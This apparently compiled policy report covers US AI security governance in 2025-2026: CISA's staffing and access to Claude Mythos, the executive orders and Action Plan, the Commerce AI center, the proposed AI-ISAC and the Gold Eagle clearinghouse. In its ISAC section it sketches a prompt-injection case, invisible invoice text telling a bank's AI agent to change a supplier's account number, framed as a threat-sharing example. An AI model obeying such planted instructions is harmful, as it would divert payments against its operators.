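CISA appointed Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer in 2024. She had led the agency's AI work as a senior adviser since 2023. The officer's job was to make sure that CISA used AI responsibly and to help infrastructure companies develop and adopt it safely. Both duties came from the roadmap, so the post made one senior person responsible for much of it.

Einstein left in 2025. In May 2026 Axios reported that CISA had never replaced her.

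The chief AI officer vacancy probably affects coordination more than the writing of AI guidance, which other employees could still do. CISA's AI work involves its own software, advice to companies, cooperation with AI developers and talks with the White House. Without a chief AI officer, it is less clear who sets priorities among these, or who was responsible for noticing that the roadmap had no successor.

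### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave more than 40 organizations access so they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Two unnamed sources told Axios that CISA was not among the organizations given access (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

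Other parts of the government were ahead of CISA in getting access to the model. The NSA was using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department's AI center was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. CISA knew about the threat from an Anthropic briefing on what the model could do, but it couldn't test the model on the systems it protects.

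It is less clear why, since CISA and Anthropic declined to comment and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had slowed it down. Anthropic chose the first users, so the selection doesn't directly show how the White House ranked its agencies. Andersen had told lawmakers the week before that CISA's resources were "more limited than I would like", which is consistent with a capacity problem but doesn't prove one.

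By June, officials were discussing a much larger role for CISA, in which it would coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies, according to three sources cited in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026).

CISA got full access in June, well after the NSA, and was using the model by July. The delay is good evidence that CISA was not an automatic choice for early access, which is surprising given its responsibility for defending civilian networks. It is weaker evidence that CISA faced a lasting exclusion.

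### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026 to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure organizations. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

Geller reported that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the force in November, and that experts thought its absence could hamper the force's work with infrastructure operators.

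Their concern makes sense because dealing with those operators is a large part of CISA's job. Axios noted in April that security teams at infrastructure companies have often relied on CISA to pass on warnings from other sectors and help them decide which problems to fix first. A White House task force can call the heads of the big AI companies, but it has no field staff who know the engineers at a rural electricity cooperative. It would have to build those contacts, use CISA's or work without them.

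CISA's earlier experience suggests that its omission from public accounts of the task force was more than a publicity choice. Before Trump signed the June order, Andersen joined early White House calls about Mythos and similar models, but one source told Axios that he had little influence on the process. CISA employees could still be advising the task force privately, and the task force may prefer to talk publicly about the president and the AI companies.

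Politics may be part of the explanation. Another unnamed source told Axios that the name CISA reminds Trump of Chris Krebs, the agency's first director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. One person's account of the president's thinking is weak evidence by itself, but Trump also fired Krebs in 2020 and signed a memorandum in April 2025 that portrayed him as a threat to national security.

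Clayton's temporary job gives the force's leader broader power over cybersecurity. A former CISA official told Sabin that this could concentrate authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton's duties already overlapped with cybersecurity and that he meant to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies. Whether CISA gains or loses probably depends on whether Clayton decides he needs its contacts.

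### New duties and the November memo

The June order is the best evidence that the administration still wants CISA to work on AI. Among other duties, it directed CISA to help write guidance on defending civilian agencies' networks and to help get AI security tools to state governments, rural hospitals and community banks. Unlike Andersen's assurances, the order is a public document, so outsiders can check what CISA delivers against it.

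In the week after Trump signed the order, Andersen said CISA would give federal agencies access to certain AI platforms within days, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He also promised binding directives on how agencies should manage software flaws. A small team can write such a directive, but checking that dozens of agencies have complied takes more people.

AI could make up for some of the missing staff. Aaron Turner, an adviser at IANS, warned that the remaining employees would have to use AI tools to evaluate AI models, and the firm advised companies to stop waiting for federal advisories. Relying on AI this way is riskiest if nobody has time to check the results. The trade-off looks much better for finding flaws in source code, where an engineer can confirm whether a reported bug is real.

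Andersen set out the agency's wider goals for fiscal 2027 in an internal memo dated November 2. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that his top priorities included leading national cyber defense and protecting the most important infrastructure. He wanted CISA to disrupt major threats, reduce weaknesses that many organizations share, and understand how a failure in one sector could spread to others. He told senior leaders to keep these priorities in mind in every decision.

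None of these goals is specific to AI, but AI is relevant to all of them. For example, if many hospitals and power companies rely on the same model, a flaw in that model is a weakness they share. CISA could do a lot of AI security work under the memo without labeling it as AI work.

The memo is hard to reconcile with Trump's 2027 budget request. CISA's National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center develops software for studying risks that cross from one sector to another, including risks from new technologies. This work is close to the first thing Andersen asked for. The budget request would cut $18.5 million from the center, which is most of its budget, and more than half of the $64 million for another team that analyzes infrastructure risks.

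## Security provisions of the 2025 AI Action Plan and the 2026 executive order

Trump replaced some of the AI security instructions he revoked in January 2025, but he took more than sixteen months to issue an order of comparable weight, and that order addresses different issues. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, mainly concerns the use of AI for hacking. It set firm deadlines for defending government networks and for giving officials an early look at the most capable models. It did not bring back the yearly risk assessments for infrastructure sectors, the effort to make security guidelines mandatory, or the reports that Biden required from AI developers. Most of the provisions for protecting AI systems themselves are in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose security recommendations have no deadlines.

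### Executive Order 14306 and flaws in AI software

Biden signed a broad cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14144, on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. Trump left the order in force but amended it on June 6, 2025, through *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), which deleted some provisions, reworded others and rewrote the section on AI. GovCIO Media's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order* described the changes as "rolling back 'burdensome' software requirements and refocusing AI security".

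The rewritten AI section, now part of Executive Order 14306, contains two instructions, both with a deadline of November 1, 2025. One requires several agencies to give academics access to their existing datasets for cyber defense research, as far as national security and business confidentiality allow.

The other required the heads of the Defense Department, DHS and the national intelligence office to add flaws in AI software to their agencies' existing procedures for software flaws, including the tracking and reporting of incidents. They also had to share "indicators of compromise" for AI systems, which are traces that an attacker leaves behind and might include a doctored training file.

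This instruction overlaps with CISA's promise in the roadmap to bring AI flaws into existing programs, but a president signed it and it has a deadline. It is also narrower, because it covers how three parts of the government manage flaws, not how AI companies fix them. It omits the Commerce Department, which runs the public catalog of known software flaws. A separate clause exempts national security systems from the AI section, so the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies didn't have to apply it to their most sensitive networks.

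Trump did not require the three officials to publish anything about how they carried out the instruction, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they met the November deadline.

### What the Action Plan recommended

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) seven weeks later. It lists "recommended policy actions" under each heading and usually names an agency to lead them. None of the security recommendations has its own deadline, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expected agencies to carry out the plan in six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That period would have ended by July 2026.

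| Recommendation | Lead | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advise companies on fixing and responding to AI-specific flaws and threats | DHS | Several guides and an alert from CISA and its partners |
| Pass on what federal agencies know about AI flaws to companies | None named | Unclear |
| Refine the Defense Department's AI frameworks and toolkits | Defense Department | Unclear |
| Publish an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Unclear |
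| Bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Unclear |
| Add AI to CISA's incident and vulnerability response playbooks | None named | Unclear |
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | Voluntary testing, but the center stopped publishing its reports in 2026 |
| Assess foreign rivals' models for flaws and backdoors | CAISI | At least one assessment of a Chinese model in 2026 |
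| Write technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST | Unclear |

Guidance for companies has progressed the most, although the plan may not be the reason. CISA was publishing AI security advice before July 2025, and Andersen linked the 2026 guide on AI agents to Trump's cyber strategy, not to the Action Plan. Most of the new advice is about prevention, but the White House had asked for help with "remediating and responding to" AI flaws, for example when a hospital discovers that someone has tampered with its diagnostic model.

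The October 2026 guidance for frontier developers is the result that most closely matches a recommendation in the plan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan recommended that CAISI work with DHS and the Defense Department to help AI developers protect their technology from theft and sabotage. CAISI, under its new name, issued the guidance with CISA, which is part of DHS, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The guidance appeared about three months after the end of the period Kratsios had mentioned.

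In the 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House wrote that all AI in safety-critical or homeland security uses should be secure by design, and should be able to detect changes in its own performance and warn of attacks such as data poisoning. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) noted that this built on earlier efforts. But the White House assigned both tasks under the secure-by-design heading to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and neither to CISA, which started the government's Secure by Design initiative.

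The White House recommended that CISA revise its incident response playbooks to take account of AI and to require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI. These playbooks guide federal agencies through their own incidents, whereas the AI playbook that CISA released in January 2025 covers voluntary sharing between companies and the government. Consultation is useful because a security team may know how to isolate a hacked server but not how to tell whether a language model's strange answers come from an attack or a bad update. As of May 2026, CISA had not replaced its own chief AI officer, so it would have had trouble following the recommendation itself.

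The AI Action Plan also recommends that the Defense Department, DHS and the intelligence director's office "encourage the responsible sharing" of information about AI flaws as part of carrying out Executive Order 14306. This ties the recommendation to a deadline of November 1, 2025. The wording is weaker than the order's, which required the officials to share signs of compromise.

CAISI received the largest share of the security work. It was to test American frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and to look for backdoors in rivals' models. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. In July 2026, NIST also launched a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described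 it as a way to grade models in selected areas using data that only the platform provides.

Cybersecurity Dive doubted from the start that CAISI could handle so much work, because NIST was losing AI and cyber researchers. The White House seems to have known about the staffing problem, since it also recommended that NIST and other agencies prioritize hiring leading AI researchers.

### Executive Order 14409's instructions on defense

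Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

The biggest difference between the Action Plan and the 2026 executive order is that the plan makes recommendations while the order sets requirements. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says what agencies "shall" do, usually within 30 or 60 days. Trump could have used the order to make the plan's security recommendations mandatory too, but it doesn't mention the plan, CISA's playbooks or secure by design.

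The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, had until July 2 to release binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, "and other guidance as appropriate". The directives and guidance were meant to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems, start or expand programs for AI-based defensive tools, and help other organizations get such tools. The order also allows CISA to help those organizations get access to the most capable AI models "where appropriate".

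On June 4, Andersen told a conference in Baltimore that CISA would issue a directive addressing the first purpose by the end of the week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). CISA issued it on June 10, a few days later than he had promised but three weeks before the order's deadline.

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 is about patching, so the headline's phrase "AI security directive" is misleading. CISA (2026) described the directive as requiring agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly while deferring action on lower-risk ones. It combines and improves two older patching directives. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) explains that each flaw's risk level now sets the deadline for fixing it. The shortest deadline is three days, according to the headline of iTnews'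 *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*.

This is a reasonable response to AI-driven attacks, even though the rules apply to ordinary software. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within days, agencies have to fix the dangerous flaws first and let others wait. But the directive does little for the order's third purpose, because CISA can't issue directives to rural hospitals or community banks. Those organizations depend on whatever services and tools CISA can offer them.

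Several other instructions concern defense. Trump told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The White House budget office had 30 days to look for grant money that could go to AI tools for finding software flaws, and the personnel office had 60 days to widen a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. The attorney general was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the relevant criminal laws already covered such conduct.

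### Early access to powerful models

Section 3 of the order creates a way for the government to examine powerful models before most other people can use them. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to design it in consultation with the White House and NIST. It works like this:

1. The government builds a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
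2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it, under rules that protect the developer's secrets, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses.

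The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a company gives its partners the model a month before the public release, officials could have it two months before the public does. The order doesn't specify what happens if a company releases a model directly to the public.

The order gives the director of the NSA the central decision but is unclear about what that decision covers. After a clause about determining the threshold for covered models, it assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, that means the director sets the threshold. Cooley reads it as the power to designate individual models. Mingyan Liu concludes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director does both. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and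 CISA's director, but doesn't need their agreement.

Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the authority and expertise to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the government's assessments and leave the final decision to the agencies. She accepts that this would take time and money, but argues that both are manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

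There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. A published test would show hostile governments what US officials can detect, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Liu's proposal would keep the test secret, since the research centers already do classified work.

Secrecy is harder to defend in the selection of trusted partners. Liu found no public criteria for choosing them, and she wants NIST to publish some. With early access, a bank could search its own systems with a powerful model a month before criminals get something similar, which would give it time to fix what it finds. Without public criteria, a small utility can't tell whether it qualifies for the same access.

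### Is the arrangement voluntary?

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to license AI models, but the provision leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. Congress could still create a licensing requirement, and a later president could take a different approach.

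Cooley advised its clients that participation is voluntary and that the order creates no new civil liability. The order's text clearly supports both points. It is less certain whether companies can comfortably refuse. Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026) still listed this as an open question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The government is a large customer for AI, and the Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A developer that declined to share a model might worry about its government contracts even if it had broken no rule.

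### The August 2026 deadline

The White House appears to have met its deadline for the framework. Officials announced that the framework was final on August 3, the Monday after the deadline, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had finished on time. The order required agencies to design a framework but did not require them to publish it.

The White House is the only source for this, however. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials didn't release the document, the measures used in testing or a starting date. Constantin added that they wouldn't reveal who had seen it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed that the framework was about hacking and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

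*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 3 that the group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the White House framework for testing AI models. A week later, the framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government then released 132 pages of records. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who received them from Protect Democracy, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Marcus described the framework as a way of evaluating which models "can be released". That goes further than the order, which provides for access but not a veto. Without the full framework, it is hard to check how officials use it.

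The secrecy also limits the framework's value as guidance. The DHS guidelines that Biden ordered in 2023 were public, so a water company could read them and decide what to do. A developer can learn from a classified test that its model is unusually dangerous, but other organizations can't use the test to learn how to defend against such a model.

Trump added another voluntary measure in September 2026, asking leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor what the companies did.

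### The Commerce Department's AI center

The center that the Action Plan put in charge of testing has had three names in under two years. The second name change mattered less than the changes in who runs the center.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) wrote the next day that the change moved the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". He found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted a more favorable reaction that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

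There was evidence for both readings. The center continued to test models and make voluntary agreements with developers. But it also became industry's main point of contact in the government, and its duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries. An agency that serves companies and represents their interests abroad may find it awkward to publish bad news about their products.

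The change from CAISI to CAISSI looks cosmetic. NIST now lists almost word for word the duties that SSTI listed when CAISI began, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change came within weeks of Trump's September 2026 order on terminology, which probably prompted it. NIST's page still uses the old name for the GLM-5.2 assessment.

The center has had no stable leadership during this time. The Associated Press reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The center still had no permanent director in November. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

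Control of the center has been moving toward the White House. Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it in about April 2026, and that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to the two men. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Cairncross left his post that month, so the arrangement may already have changed.

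The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It did release a draft on measuring uplift in late November, but that draft covers how to test models. It doesn't provide test results that a hospital, for example, could use to choose between two AI products.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, in which case the center would have more power inside the government but the public would learn less from it.

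Executive Order 14409 reduced the center's role in assessing models' hacking abilities. The Action Plan had given the center the lead in testing them, but the order puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models meet its threshold and gives NIST only a consulting role. The order's test doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, so the center's role there is unaffected.

### Comparing the three regimes

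The table shows who leads each main duty and how much force it has.

| Duty | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess AI risks in each infrastructure sector | Sector agencies and regulators, with CISA; required yearly | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Advise infrastructure owners | DHS; required by a deadline, with a later effort to make the advice mandatory | DHS; recommended | CISA; required by a deadline, "as appropriate" |
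| Use AI to defend government systems | Defense Department and DHS; trials required by a deadline | Encouraged, but no specific task | CISA; programs and directives required by a deadline |
| Manage flaws in AI systems | No separate task | DHS and others; recommended | No separate task |
| Learn about the most powerful models | Commerce Department; developers had to report | CAISI; voluntary testing | NSA, Treasury and CISA; voluntary access |
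| Get outside advice on AI safety and security | DHS; advisory board required | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Promote the US approach abroad | DHS and State Department; plan required | State and Commerce Departments; recommended | No equivalent |

The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's approach of working "hand-in-hand" with industry. The "top-down" label fairly describes the reporting requirement Biden imposed on developers of the most powerful models. It is less fair to the rest of his infrastructure program, because companies were free to ignore the 2024 guidelines. Both presidents gave their compulsory instructions mostly to government agencies.

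Two duties that Biden imposed have returned in another form. His small trial of AI tools for finding software flaws has become a larger effort that includes CISA's programs and the Treasury's clearinghouse. The government also has a formal way again to learn about powerful models before their release. The new version could be more informative in one respect, because testers with access to a model can try things its developer never thought to report. But a developer can now decline to take part, which Biden's rule did not allow.

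Neither document replaces the sector assessments, the advisory board or the effort to make the guidelines mandatory. Losing the assessments probably hurts guidance the most, even though GAO found the first round weak, because they were the government's only regular, sector-by-sector review of where infrastructure companies were using AI and what could go wrong. The people who write guidance need that information.

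The protection of AI systems themselves is a less obvious gap. Executive Order 14409 gives no instructions about poisoned training data, stolen models or hidden commands that trick an AI agent, although its policy statement mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft. Those problems were central to CISA's roadmap. The federal response to them now depends on the Action Plan's recommendations and one paragraph of Executive Order 14306, while attacks that use AI are covered by an order with deadlines. Agencies can still write guidance on these problems, and they have, but when staff are short, work with a deadline usually comes first.

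The NSA gained the most from the new arrangements. It was already a leading author of joint guidance, and its director now makes the final decision on which models need special handling. The Treasury gained a cybersecurity role it didn't have under Biden's order. The Commerce Department lost its compulsory reports from developers, and then much of its leading role in testing models for hacking risks.

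On paper, CISA has a more explicit role in AI security than it had before 2025. Biden's order left most of the agency's part implicit, while Trump's gives it the job of writing the directives, a share in designing the framework for frontier models and a consulting role in the clearinghouse. But Trump made the order's duties "subject to the availability of appropriations", and two months earlier he had asked Congress to cut CISA's budget.

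## The proposed AI information-sharing center

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it existed, and the last official update on its progress was from February. The government has launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, but it would not do the AI-ISAC's main job. Since January 2025, Congress and DHS have weakened some of the legal protection and funding that sharing threat information relies on.

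### How an ISAC works

An ISAC collects warnings from organizations in one sector, such as water, finance or health care, and passes them to the rest. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026), Jeremy Brown of the security company Trinity Cyber describes similar work at the Cyber Threat Alliance, where cybersecurity companies trade information. He explains that somebody has to examine the evidence, decide what is safe to share and then use what others have found. His company contributes several thousand indicators of compromise every week.

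For example, a bank might use an AI agent to read invoices and prepare payments. An attacker could send an invoice containing invisible text that instructs the agent to change a supplier's account number.

1. The bank's security team notices the change, stops the payment and works out how the trick worked.
2. The team sends the finance sector's ISAC the hidden text, the sender's address and the attacker's account number. It leaves out anything about customers.
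3. The ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others and add advice, such as removing invisible text before an agent reads a document.
4. Other banks receive the warning, block the sender and search their own records. One of them finds the same invoice waiting for payment.
5. The ISAC passes the warning to the ISACs of other sectors, since hospitals and power companies pay invoices too.

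The first bank gains little from step 2, because it has already stopped the attack. It also takes a risk, since a regulator might ask why the agent could change account numbers at all, and a supplier might sue. Companies' lawyers therefore care a great deal about what protection the companies get for sharing.

### The proposal since July 2025

The Action Plan gave DHS, the Commerce Department's AI center and the Office of the National Cyber Director the task of creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. The center was to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. "AI-security threat" could mean threats to AI systems, threats from attackers who use AI, or both. Cybersecurity Dive took it to mean both and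 expected the center to warn about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models.

Nick Andersen, who then ran CISA's Cybersecurity Division, gave the fullest update on February 3, 2026. "It's a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through," he told reporters, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials had not yet chosen a design. Andersen said they had "a couple of different options" and that he knew of no timeline.

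The biggest open question was how to divide leadership between government and industry. Andersen wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*. He also worried that companies might dislike the government's center and set up a rival.

Officials have said little about the AI-ISAC in public since then. The White House (2026) did not mention it in the July statement announcing Gold Eagle. On November 12, the president's AI task force discussed possible ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response,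 so the White House is now working on much the same problem through a different body.

DHS may have finished the memo without announcing it. But companies would need to know about the AI-ISAC to join it, so the lack of public news about it is fairly strong evidence that it isn't operating. Nobody seems to have canceled it.

The delay has several plausible causes. The Action Plan set no deadline for the AI-ISAC, whereas Gold Eagle came from an executive order and launched six weeks after Trump signed it. All three bodies responsible for the AI-ISAC have also changed leaders since February, and in late November the White House said it was reorganizing its cyber operations and policy, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The change at CISA should have helped, because Andersen, who became acting director, knew the plan well.

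### Does AI need its own center?

The best argument for an AI-ISAC is that many sectors use the same few AI models. If an attacker learns to trick one of them, a bank, a hospital and a water company could all be at risk, but each would report the attack to a different ISAC. A single center could spot the pattern sooner. It would also give AI developers, who can see how people misuse their models, one place to send warnings for infrastructure companies.

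Hersman (2026) called for a similar center, an "AI threat fusion center," in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, a year after the Action Plan came out. She began with Anthropic's decision to slow the release of a model because of its hacking abilities. In a later interview, *The Case for the Creation of an AI Threat Fusion Center*, Hersman and Wiley (2026) discussed why such a center would be worth its upfront cost.

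The information technology sector's ISAC argued against a new body soon after the White House proposed it. In IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the organization made four main points:

- AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or for custom malware.
- Nothing stops the government from sharing what it knows about AI threats today, through channels that ISACs already trust.
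- Existing ISACs already share such information. The IT-ISAC has dedicated forums for it, and the National Council of ISACs connects the sectors.
- Each sector's ISAC knows its members and can adapt advice to their needs.

The IT-ISAC stands to benefit if existing ISACs keep this work, but its first point is strong. CISA concluded in its November 2026 alert that attackers with AI agents were using familiar techniques faster. A company facing these attacks needs warnings quickly, and it is more likely to act on one from an ISAC it has worked with for years.

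The point is less convincing for attacks on AI systems. Poisoning a training dataset or hiding an instruction to an agent involves a new kind of target as well as a new tool, and a sector ISAC may have few people who can analyze such attacks. The second point also suggests that building a center might not change much, because if the government could have shared its information all along, the lack of a center was never the obstacle.

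Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told CyberScoop in July 2026 that existing channels could probably serve as models for tracking AI threats, but that policymakers still had a lot to learn about them (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). He said that phishing done with AI might prove no different from ordinary phishing, or that AI might change it in some fundamental way that calls for new kinds of sharing.

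One compromise would be an AI group shared by the existing ISACs, with its own specialists but no separate membership. It would cost less than a new organization and use relationships the ISACs already have. Andersen's "different options" might have included something like this, though he didn't describe them.

In August 2026, before the government had decided on its center, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the plan six months after Andersen had warned about a "separate, parallel group". SAFE was then only a proposal, but if it succeeds, the government will find it harder to persuade AI companies to join another center. Companies can still report AI incidents to CISA under its January 2025 playbook.

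### How Gold Eagle works

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse addresses a different problem. AI models now find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software say AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed them. The administration launched Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026 (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, 2026), and the Treasury manages it with CISA and the Defense Department.

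Public descriptions are brief, but together they suggest this sequence:

1. **Scanning.** Government and industry teams use AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search software for flaws. The clearinghouse tries to keep them from searching the same code.
2. **Intake.** Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can submit one.
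3. **Validation and removal of duplicates.** The system checks whether each flaw is real and combines repeated reports. If thirty researchers point the same model at the same program, they may well send in the same bug thirty times.
4. **Prioritization.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to deal with first.
5. **Disclosure.** The institute's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the software's maker privately.
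6. **Patching.** The maker fixes the flaw, sometimes with help, and the clearinghouse tells agencies and infrastructure operators what to install.

A senior official said that at launch the clearinghouse was receiving and validating reports but was still building a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

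VINCE is older than Gold Eagle, although some coverage of the launch described VINCE as new. It is the main tool for CISA's ordinary disclosure program, and the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA's instruction to keep using it for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that adds capacity to VINCE for AI-generated reports. This description is much more modest than the "new operational model for cyber defense" that the White House had announced a month earlier. CISA may have been describing only its own part, but its description better fits what the clearinghouse was known to be doing.

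### Has Gold Eagle produced results?

The government doesn't seem to have published any figures on Gold Eagle's work. The White House wrote in July that the program had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but didn't say how many. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found that the program's value was still unclear.

Useful figures would include how many reports Gold Eagle receives, how many describe real, previously unreported flaws, and how long makers take to fix them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline early, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A lack of such figures also makes it hard to judge CISA's work before 2025.

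Experts had the most doubts about scanning and validation. Moussouris said the government could coordinate only people who agreed to take part, while researchers elsewhere would keep scanning whatever they liked. She thought a more realistic goal was for federal agencies to stop duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs a similar project called Athena, said organizations had already become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

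They were more hopeful about the later steps. Officials often know which flaws foreign governments and criminals are likely to use, so they can tell software makers what to fix first. They can also help an electricity company whose specialized equipment can't take the usual patch. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expected small local governments especially to benefit, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

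Staffing could limit both benefits. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, a critic named Krell argued that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" needed to fix flaws. He added that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing known flaws.

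Centralizing the reports also creates a very valuable target for attackers, because one break-in could expose serious, unfixed flaws in hundreds of products. Gold Eagle needs to collect enough reports to be useful while keeping as few unfixed flaws as possible in one place, which is another reason to worry about a shortage of analysts.

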